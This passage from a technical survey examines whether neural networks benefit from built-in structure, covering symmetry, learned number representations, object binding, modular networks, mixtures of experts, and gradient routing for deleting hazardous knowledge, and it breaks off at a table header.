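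This is weaker evidence against built-in symmetry than it first appears. Abramson and colleagues changed many parts at once and published no scaling curves comparing models with and without equivariance. The old component combined a symmetry that holds for every molecule with a format that suits only proteins, and they had good reason to drop the format anyway. Their choice does show that a leading laboratory found augmentation good enough and valued a simpler system. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers' time is often scarcer than compute in industry, and that equivariant models can need careful tuning.

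### The hardware lottery

Ease of engineering may also decide which ideas survive. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the algorithms it needed existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved. The breakthrough came when researchers began using graphics processors designed for video games. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics processors.

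If this argument also explains why structured designs failed, their successors may deserve another chance on better hardware. Hooker gives capsules as a recent example, citing Barham and Isard, who had trouble running them on modern chips. She concedes it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but two kinds of evidence help test the argument.

Equivariant networks often use GPUs inefficiently, yet they still scaled better than the unconstrained network when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured real training time in GPU-hours. But the best of them, eSEN, relies on a redesign. Earlier networks of its type combined geometric features through a sum over many terms, which took a lot of computation. eSEN first rotates each pair of neighbouring atoms so that the line between them points along a fixed axis, which makes most of the terms zero. It handles the remaining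 terms with ordinary linear layers, then rotates the result back. Its success therefore supports a milder version of Hooker's argument, that fitting the chip matters and that researchers can sometimes rearrange the mathematics to achieve it.

The other evidence comes from designs that later received custom code. The product-key memory in Narang and colleagues' study lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.798, but an inefficient implementation made it 14 times slower than the standard transformer, so anyone judging by speed would have rejected it. Engineers at Meta later wrote faster code for this kind of memory, and models that used it outperformed generic models with nearly the same compute. Faster kernels did not make capsule networks competitive, because the networks still became less accurate as researchers added layers. In these two cases, faster code was enough only for the design that already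 performed well apart from its speed.

The available tools can also favour built-in structure. Hooker describes how the programming languages LISP and Prolog suited the hand-written rules of early AI and made neural networks awkward to program. Rule-based systems had better tools for decades, but neural networks still overtook them.

### Exact symmetries and guesses

These results suggest a distinction between built-in structure that is known to be exact and structure that is a guess. Physicists know in advance that the rotation of a molecule is an exact symmetry, which holds for every example. Capsules relied on a guess about how a mind might divide a picture into parts, and a language model with prescribed grammatical units would rely on a similar guess about sentences. An exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so it can remain useful however much data and compute a network has. A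 mistaken guess also rules out some right answers or forces the network to work around it, which should become a greater disadvantage as a generic competitor learns finer detail.

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested part of this directly by training networks with 1,185 parameters to classify points in a pattern of identical petals. A network that averaged its output over the correct rotations of each point needed fewer examples than an unconstrained one. A network that averaged over the same number of rotations, but by the wrong angle, did worse than the unconstrained one. Adly calls the study exploratory and considers this last result its clearest finding. An unconstrained network trained on rotated copies of the examples matched the first network exactly if it also averaged over the correct rotations when tested, so in this experiment the benefit did not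 depend on building the symmetry into the architecture.

Knowing the right rule is not enough if training still has to find weights that obey it. The designers of neural arithmetic units knew the rules of arithmetic, but their units obeyed them only at certain weights, which training often failed to find. An equivariant layer obeys its symmetry at every setting of its weights, including the random ones at the start. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's failed penalty fits this explanation, since it encouraged the symmetry without guaranteeing it. Many layers of named concepts also depend on a loss term for their meaning, but the penalty result concerns a symmetry and may not apply to them.

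The distinction between exact symmetries and guesses about the data has exceptions. DeepSeek's lookup tables rely on a guess about language, that short runs of words are useful units, and they still beat a strong generic network. AlphaFold 3 did well without building in a symmetry that holds exactly in its domain. The evidence in favour of exact symmetries comes mainly from two studies of simulated physics problems, which disagree about whether symmetry improves the scaling exponent or provides a fixed offset. Brehmer and colleagues' largest run used about a millionth of the compute of a large language model. Nobody has measured a scaling exponent for capsules or writable memories, which are designs built on guesses. The claim that exact symmetries can keep helping at larger scales therefore has moderate support within physics, while the claim that guesses usually stop helping rests mostly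 on designs that failed for several reasons at once.

Language offers fewer chances to use the favourable kind of structure. Physicists can write down how the forces in a molecule change when it rotates, but no comparable rule gives the new meaning of a sentence when two of its words are swapped.

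## What generic networks learn without built-in structure

Designers can rarely write down the right structure for a sentence or a photograph, yet generic networks handle both. One explanation is that networks learn useful structure on their own during training, which would make the designer's version unnecessary. Researchers can test this by looking inside trained networks for structure that earlier designers tried to build in, such as exact arithmetic and separate objects. They have found parts of both, but other parts are missing, sometimes even in larger networks.

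### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters as they added whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models contained no arithmetic unit but answered 77% to 98% of the problems correctly. Each number was a single token, so it had one vector at every layer.

The vectors for successive numbers followed a regular pattern. One component grows steadily with the number, while others go round in circles and return to the same point after every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A curve that circles while moving forward is a helix, and the researchers describe the pattern as a generalised one:

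h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the vector for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted to the data. The formula uses only nine functions of a, although h(a) has 4,096 entries in GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely.

On a circle, addition is rotation. Take 7 + 5 on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36°. The number 7 sits at 252° and 5 at 180°. Together they make 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. That is the last digit of 12. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, but it could find the coordinates of the sum from

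cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and a similar formula for the sine. The two cosines are −0.31 and −1 and the two sines are −0.95 and 0, so the result is 0.31, the cosine of 72°.

The circle with period 100 gives 25.2° + 18° = 43.2°, which stands for 12 itself. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 12 into 11. The circle with period 10 separates them by 36°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use several circles for the same reason people add with decimal digits instead of slide rules.

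A pattern in the vectors might play no part in the calculation, so the researchers tested it with *activation patching*, which replaces an activation during a run and measures the effect. For example, they could run a model on "3 + 5", replace the vector for 3 with the fitted helix for 7, and measure how much the model's score for "12" rose. In GPT-J, inserting the real vector for the new number raised the new answer's score by 8.3 on average at the best layer. Inserting the helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for a fit using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. Removing the helix from the vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

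The researchers also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last position. The feedforward layers from 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the rotation, and only suppose that it uses the trigonometric formula above. The helix also captured less of what the model used for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing and rounding down, so the model's representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

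### Similar encodings in different models

A helix in one model could be an accident of its training. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares the vectors that eight models from three families assign to numbers before any layer processes them. The 63 strongest wave frequencies were the same in all eight models. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, which makes the match look cleaner than it is. But the models also agreed more on numbers than on other tokens at every count up to about 250.

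On multiplication and division problems that models had got wrong, they then shifted the activations towards the wave pattern of the right answer. Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors. The method requires knowing the answer, so it is useful for testing the mechanism but not for fixing the models' errors.

These results are good evidence that generic networks can find structure that nobody specified, and that separate training runs find much the same structure. Designers did influence this structure in one way, by giving all eight models a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. A model that reads digits one at a time must also learn to combine them.

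### Where learned arithmetic breaks down

A good encoding of numbers is not enough for long multiplication. In 12 × 34, the tens digit depends on 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10. The network has to write 0 and carry 1, and the hundreds digit is then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits, four directly and six through the carry.

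In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained small transformers on 80,800 problems of this size. With ordinary training, a two-layer network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It learned the first digit and the last two quickly, and one more later, but it never learned the four in the middle. A 12-layer network failed in the same way.

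The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when the researchers changed only the training. At first, every example included the written steps of the calculation. After each pass through the data, they deleted a few more tokens of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network's first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at different positions in the text, and its second layer looked up the ones it needed. The network also represented digits with waves, unlike the one that failed.

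A second remedy used less guidance. Bai and colleagues added a term to the loss that trained two attention heads to predict the running sum for each digit, including the carry, and accuracy rose to 99%. The transformer could therefore represent long multiplication, but gradient descent did not find the right weights until someone who knew the task added an intermediate result to the loss. Neural arithmetic units had failed for a similar reason. Adding this small amount of structure to the loss worked when adding ten layers had not. But size also matters, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95%.

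*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes transformers' difficulty with multiplication to the input format. Transformers receive the digits in a single line, which puts digits that have to interact far apart. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is the familiar advantage of built-in structure on a task the designer fully understands, but a language model can't have a special layout for every task.

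The errors of ordinary language models also suggest that they compute some properties of an answer more reliably than others. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models, which had to answer immediately and without tools. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A network that kept the wave with period 2 but lost the finer ones would make errors like these. But the Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, and Bolton and colleagues did not look inside any of the networks to test this explanation.

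Other researchers doubt that language models have a single method for arithmetic. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that models combine many rules of thumb, each of which applies only to some inputs. It also cites a study of Anthropic's model Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92.

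Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. The two accounts may partly overlap, because a unit that responds whenever a sum ends in 2 follows a rule of thumb and also detects a position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses. The evidence that models encode numbers in a regular way is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use a regular procedure to operate on them.

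### Exact arithmetic outside the network

Language models can avoid many of these errors by not calculating everything internally, for example by writing out the steps. Once a model has written a partial product, attention can look it up like any other token in the text, so no single pass through the layers has to combine ten products and their carries.

The other way is to use a tool. The model writes a line of code such as "4821 * 7396", and a separate program runs it on an ordinary processor and inserts the result into the text. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often do this for larger calculations. The model still has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly, but the multiplication is exact.

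Unlike the NALU, a calculator needs no training, and people can read its inputs and outputs. Generic networks learned an approximate version of arithmetic, and they also learned to write text that a precise program such as a calculator can use. This weakens the claim that generic networks won because they learned the right structure themselves.

### Objects without slots

In vision, slot attention (Locatello and colleagues, 2020) separated objects almost perfectly in rendered scenes but had more trouble with photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer and colleagues (2022) made slots work on photographs by training them to reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision transformer instead of the pixels. The slots thus relied on useful features that a generic network had already learned.

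In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) separate objects without slots. A general segmentation model, which outlines the things in a picture, cuts out each object, and an ordinary image network then processes each one separately. As with the calculator, the structure comes from a separate program. The researchers report that this method recognises objects against misleading backgrounds better than slots do.

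Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether a generic network already separates objects internally. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and keeps one vector for each. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's activations without changing the network, to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. For patch vectors x and y, it computes

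σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where σ is the sigmoid and training sets W₁, W₂ and b. The formula resembles the match between a query and a key in attention, so a transformer could use the same information to decide which patches to attend to. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Training task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give consistent outputs for different views of a picture | 90.2% |
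| Vision transformer with labels | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four networks are vision transformers of a similar size, so the differences probably come mainly from what they were trained to do. A generic architecture does not guarantee that a network will learn to group patches into objects.

Li and colleagues also checked whether DINOv2 uses the information. They shuffled the component of each patch's vector that the probe relies on among the patches. A measure of how well the network's features separate individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the loss on the network's original training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. They assumed that the probe isolates object membership from other features, which they acknowledge is a simplification, so the shuffling may also have damaged other information.

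What the network learns is also different from a set of slots. In a test picture with two identical red cars, the middle layers distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly treated all red cars as the same. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal weakens with distance. In DINOv3, a newer version of the network, the probe gave two neighbouring patches of a large object a 74% probability of belonging together, but only 50% to patches at opposite ends. Singal describes the decline with the formula

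P(d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance between the patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is the level that remains at long range.

That remaining level seems to depend more on the type of object than on the individual object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. It correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs of patches that belonged together for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. It also grouped a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it grouped two other parts of the mug, so it did not represent the handle as a separate object.

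Since nearby patches usually look alike, part of the original 90% must reflect closeness and resemblance. Singal tested this with a simple measure of similarity between patch vectors, which showed less than half of the same-class effect. So the network has learned something more specific than resemblance, but it doesn't have one clean representation per object. It may not need one if it only has to name or outline things, because information about pairs of patches can be enough to do that well. A list of objects would help a program that has to count identical cars.

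### Which attribute belongs to whom

Language models have to solve a related problem when a text mentions several people. If Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, a model has to represent which person lives in which city, not just that all four names occur in the text. Programming languages handle this by assigning values to variables, and classical AI systems had explicit mechanisms for it.

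Transformers appear to learn a version of this. Two studies described by Li and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) and Dai and colleagues (2024), found that language models add a small code, which works like a shared label, to the activations for a name and its matching attribute. By editing this code, researchers could make a model attach an attribute to a different person. The label has no fixed meaning, much like a variable name, so the same mechanism can link any name to any attribute.

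The mechanism is not always reliable in generic networks. Image generators, for example, sometimes give sunglasses to both a cat and a dog when the user asked for them on only one. Greff and colleagues used the red apple and the green pear to illustrate this kind of mix-up. Training has reduced the problem without built-in slots, but has not eliminated it.

### The case that ordinary training produces tangles

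Kumar and colleagues argue that a network can perform well without having a good internal representation. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce what they call *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several unconnected copies, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. They compare such representations to code in which someone has pasted slightly different versions of the same procedure into many files.

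Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked and letting a program vary them. A small network draws each picture by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. The researchers took a network that draws a skull and used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to draw the same picture. The two skulls looked the same. Because the input is a position, the researchers could display the activation of each internal unit as a picture.

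In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and later layers built on it. Changing one particular weight opened and closed the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Changing any of its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

This shows that two networks can behave identically and differ greatly inside, but it is weaker evidence about large models. A network that has to reproduce only one picture gains nothing from finding rules that also apply to other pictures. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might discover their symmetry. The people who bred the skull may also have preferred symmetrical images along the way.

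Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used different methods for the two. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it, just as the trained skull network's output looks perfect despite its fractured internals. That is possible, but then good behaviour can't refute the hypothesis, and researchers have to look inside the models to test it. Studies of how models represent numbers have found an encoding much more regular than the skull network's, although the procedures that use it may well be fractured.

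Two later papers test the benefits of better organisation. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) used the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built networks by hand in which one weight controls the slope of both arms, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network on the right arm only, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better, but training also broke their symmetry when the new slope was too different from the old one. Even a well-organised network may therefore lose its organisation when developers continue to train it.

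Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, encouraged such organisation during training. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and added a penalty to the first network's loss when its activations were hard to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. On division modulo 97, a small transformer learned to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps with the penalty as without it. This comparison excludes the computation used to train the second network, and nobody has yet shown the same benefit in a large language model.

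This penalty favors regularity of any kind, so unlike Bai and colleagues' running sum, it doesn't require the designer to know how to solve the task. For the same reason, an inspector can't tell from the penalty what the resulting patterns mean.

### Finding structure and reading it

People may miss a regular structure that a generic network has learned if they test for the wrong shape. Researchers had earlier tried to read numbers from language models with probes designed for straight-line patterns, and the low accuracy suggested that the models stored numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, used a probe designed for wave patterns and recovered the numbers almost perfectly from most of the models they tested.

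General-purpose tools can mislead in the same way. Štefánik and colleagues studied long numbers that are split into several tokens, and tested how much of the number a model keeps in the vector for the last token. A standard tool for translating activations into words recovered earlier tokens at most half the time, and recovered none from more than two tokens back. The wave probe recovered the token just before the last one 99% of the time. Someone using only the standard tool would have underestimated how much of the number the model kept.

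A shape that fits one model may also not fit another. OLMo 2 32B, which Kadlčík and colleagues examined, shows little of the wave pattern, and their best probe did poorly on it. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must represent numbers well in some other form, which they did not identify.

With a slot or an arithmetic unit, an inspector at least knows by convention where to look and what to expect, although training can break the convention, as it did in capsule networks. In a generic network, researchers have to guess what form a concept takes, then confirm by experiment that the network uses it, and repeat the check for each new model. They also need examples with known answers. Li and colleagues could train their probe because people had already outlined the objects in thousands of photographs. No such labels exist for a concept that people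 have not thought of.

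## Dividing a network into modules

An inspector could skip much of this searching if the network were divided into *modules*, separable parts that are each meant to do one job. Researchers have divided networks this way to answer questions step by step, to save computation and, more recently, to make dangerous knowledge removable. Undivided networks have largely replaced those assembled from named modules, but many of the largest language models are now divided to save computation.

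### A new network for every question

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a separate network for each question about a picture, using a fixed stock of small trainable parts. Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A standard grammar parser reduces it to a nested formula, roughly is(red, above(circle)), and fixed rules turn the formula into a network:

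1. Two *attend* modules each produce a heatmap of the picture, one for red things and one for circles.
2. A *re-attend* module for "above" shifts the circle heatmap upwards, so that it marks the area above the circle.
3. A *combine* module keeps the places that are active in both heatmaps.
4. A *measure* module checks whether anything is left and answers yes or no.

A later version, *Learning to Reason* (2017), gave its modules names such as "find", "filter" and "count".

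The module for "red" is used for every question about red things, so it learns from all of them. Training uses only the picture, the question and the final answer, so nothing directly teaches the module to detect red. Andreas and colleagues call the modules' names "a notational convenience". They expected the right behaviour to emerge because each module has to work in many different networks.

This seemed to work on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The modular network answered 90.6% of questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for an ordinary network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When trained only on shorter questions, it still answered 89.7% of the longest ones correctly.

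The modules did worse on photographs. Alone, they scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a recurrent network that read the question without seeing the picture. Combining the modules with a recurrent network raised the score to 54.8%, about one point above a generic network that used both picture and question. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that the parser also failed on many questions and fell back on a layout that meant little more than "what thing".

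### Modules that did not do their named jobs

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the modules did what their names described. The networks had to decide whether a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" was true of a pair of photographs. The researchers supplied the correct layout for each sentence, so parser errors could not affect the result. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected.

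The network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as the same underlying transformer without modules (71.7%). However, its "find" module scored only 0.12 for agreement with the annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.89 was the highest score possible with the available boxes. The network could therefore judge a sentence about dogs correctly even when the "find" module, where an inspector would look for them, had not located the dogs.

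Subramanian and colleagues identify two ways that one module can end up doing another's work. First, their "count" module had access to the picture's features, so it could find the objects itself. Second, the transformer's word vectors carried context. In "red car", the vector for "car" may already contain "red", in which case "find" can return only the red cars and leave "filter" with nothing to remove.

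The researchers closed both routes by giving "count" only the selected boxes and hiding the other words from each module. They also pretrained "find" and "filter" on labelled objects. The score for "find" rose to 0.52, but accuracy fell to 68.7%. More faithful modules did not generalise better to new kinds of sentence about pictures. On a reading task, though, supervising the modules' outputs raised the score on unseen types of question from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithful modules can therefore be useful, but they became reasonably faithful only with extra labels.

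Perhaps sentences about photographs do not divide neatly into steps. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, removed this doubt by generating data from known rules. In the simplest case, each example contained two inputs and a label c for the rule, and the answer was

y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

In one study, the network had exactly one module for each rule in the task. When the researchers always selected the right module, the modular network beat the others. When the network had to learn the selection, it beat an undivided network only by a small margin, and its modules often specialised poorly. In one example, a module was never active while another handled two rules. Specialisation brought large gains on tasks with many rules but only small gains on tasks with few. A useful division existed, but gradient descent did not reliably find it, as with the gate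 in neural arithmetic units.

### The mixture of experts

A mixture of experts also selects modules, but it doesn't need them to match anyone's idea of the task. It replaces the two feedforward layers that follow attention in a transformer with many parallel subnetworks, the *experts*, and a small *router* that picks a few of them for each token. For a vector x, the router computes one score per expert,

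r(x) = W_r · x

and the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts with the highest scores

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ, usually a softmax of the selected scores, add up to one. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K is 2, the first two receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the program doesn't run the other two.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from 2026, has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, as its name indicates. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight. The roughly 32 billion unused parameters therefore belong to the 248 idle experts in each layer, so each expert has 32 billion / (40 × 248) ≈ 3.2 million parameters.

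| Part of the model | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 33 billion | 1 billion |
| Everything else, including attention | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Whole model | 35 billion | 3 billion |

These figures are calculated from the rounded numbers in the model's name, but an exact count for a similar model gives similar results. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 29.8 billion of 31.7 billion parameters in the expert layers, of which 1.8 billion are active.

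The design is efficient because the computation for each token depends on the active parameters, while the amount a model can store depends on the total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older model with 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, that matched an undivided model of 70 billion. Developers can also add capacity without adding much computation. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. It has 688 billion parameters in total, but the active count stayed at 33 billion. Large lookup memories also add storage with little extra computation.

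The savings have limits. All the experts have to stay in memory, even those a token doesn't use. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also finds that mixtures of experts overfit more than undivided models when training repeats the same data.

### What the experts specialise in

A router that sent most tokens to a few experts would waste the others, so developers design it to spread tokens more evenly. In the model that *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes, the router picks 16 of 896 experts by adding a correction to each expert's score. Developers commonly use such corrections to balance the load. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that such routing is meant to balance the load, not to produce a division people can understand.

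Experts still specialise to some degree, but researchers disagree about how. Some think experts divide up subjects such as biology and programming, while others think experts mostly respond to surface features of grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts specialise more narrowly than either view suggests. In its examples, experts in early layers join fragments of words, those in middle layers handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve subject knowledge, and late ones enforce formatting.

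*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines individual units that matter for only one subject and finds that each expert contains such units for several subjects. The router sends more of a subject's text to experts with an unusually large share of that subject's units, but the median correlations are moderate, between 0.37 and 0.67, so labelling one of these experts "biology" would be partly accurate.

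Cleaner divisions appear in small models with simple categories. In the image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts handle mainly one or two classes of picture. But even in the hundred toy models trained for *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), each with ten experts, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent any single feature cleanly.

Several groups have tried to make the division more meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe MoE-X, which makes most activations inside an expert zero so that fewer features overlap, and MONET, which uses hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in the hope that each will hold one feature. Other designs change the router, for instance by giving it a description of the task or by grouping experts by language family. Very small experts make balanced routing harder, and developers have tested most interpretable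 designs only at small or moderate scale. No result yet shows that the experts in a frontier-sized model can be given labels that reliably describe what they do.

### Choosing where a capability goes

Some safety researchers want to find where a model keeps one kind of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, so that they can delete it without having to name every module. The simplest alternative is to *filter* the training data, but labels are expensive and often wrong, and a filtered model is no use to a vaccine researcher who needs that knowledge.

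Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parts of a network each training example can change. Every example comes with a mask m for the activations a in selected layers, and the program replaces a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

The function stop(a) returns the value of a but blocks the gradient, so the output equals a for any value of the mask m. Where m is 1, the network learns from the example through that unit as usual. Where m is 0, the unit still contributes to the prediction, but no gradient passes back through it.

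The researchers first tested deletion on a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. They added units to the model, directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into those units, deleted the units after training, and repaired the damage with a little more training. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of what the model had learned about forests than filtering out the labeled stories did, but the model also became worse at other stories.

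Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to *absorption*. Once the extra units respond to forests, they also respond to unlabelled forest stories and reduce the error on them, so the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn the same thing. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one entry of the internal vector, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that entry too. DEMix, an earlier design with a separate expert for each subject, showed no such effect. Deleting its forest expert improved its predictions of forest stories unless every forest story was labelled.

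The largest test in that paper was less convincing. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After repair training and retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous texts and 0.03 higher on the web text, so the remaining effect was selective but small.

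### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units in every layer for biology. A classifier's labels determined how each article affected the weights.

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
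|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Updated | Not updated |
| Labelled as another subject | Set to zero for this text, not updated | Updated |
| Unlabelled | Updated | Updated |

For the second row, the researchers trained the model to work without the reserved part. They put 90% of the non-biology text in the unlabelled group. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

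At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Its general loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. If that percentage stays the same for larger models, the disadvantage will remain small relative to total training compute.

To measure how much knowledge ends up in the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that ended up in the other weights fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

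After biology was deleted from the Wikipedia model, the model needed 350 training steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to match one that had never lost the subject. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, so deletion was about as good as never having taught the subject. A model treated with RMU, a standard *unlearning* method that scrambles a finished model's activations on chosen texts, needed only 50. Anyone with enough biology text can still restore the deleted knowledge, and a user can supply a missing fact in the prompt.

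### Tests on larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to 5 billion parameters and several subjects at once by adding a small module for each subject to every feedforward layer. During training, the label on the text, not a router, switches on the matching module. Afterwards, the developer chooses which modules to include in each user's version. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes updates the shared weights too. Updating the shared weights improves the model's command of the subject but weakens the separation.

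The researchers express performance as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. In a test on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, the model still scored 0.61 on a removed topic, compared with 0.65 when the topic was filtered out of the training data. These scores look high because ordinary English is enough to predict most of a story. In larger tests on real scientific text and code, removal became more thorough as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. This is encouraging evidence about scaling, although the researchers were able to do only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

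Small adapters, added to a finished model and each trained on one subject, did about as well as gradient routing when every text had a label. When half the labels were missing, removed subjects scored 0.60 with the gradient-routed modules and 0.85 with either adapters or filtering. Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens. They do not know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

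*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. It routes unwanted behaviour into adapters on a frozen model, so it does not test whether knowledge can be separated while a model first learns it.

Jin and colleagues instead moved knowledge that models had already learned. They started with trained mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and added eight experts to every layer. These were copies of the existing experts that hazardous texts activated more than ordinary texts did. In further training, hazardous texts updated only the new experts and the router, while the model processed ordinary texts without the new experts. The researchers then deleted the new experts and applied RMU to the remaining model. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice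 questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, and on the broad exam MMLU.

| Version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
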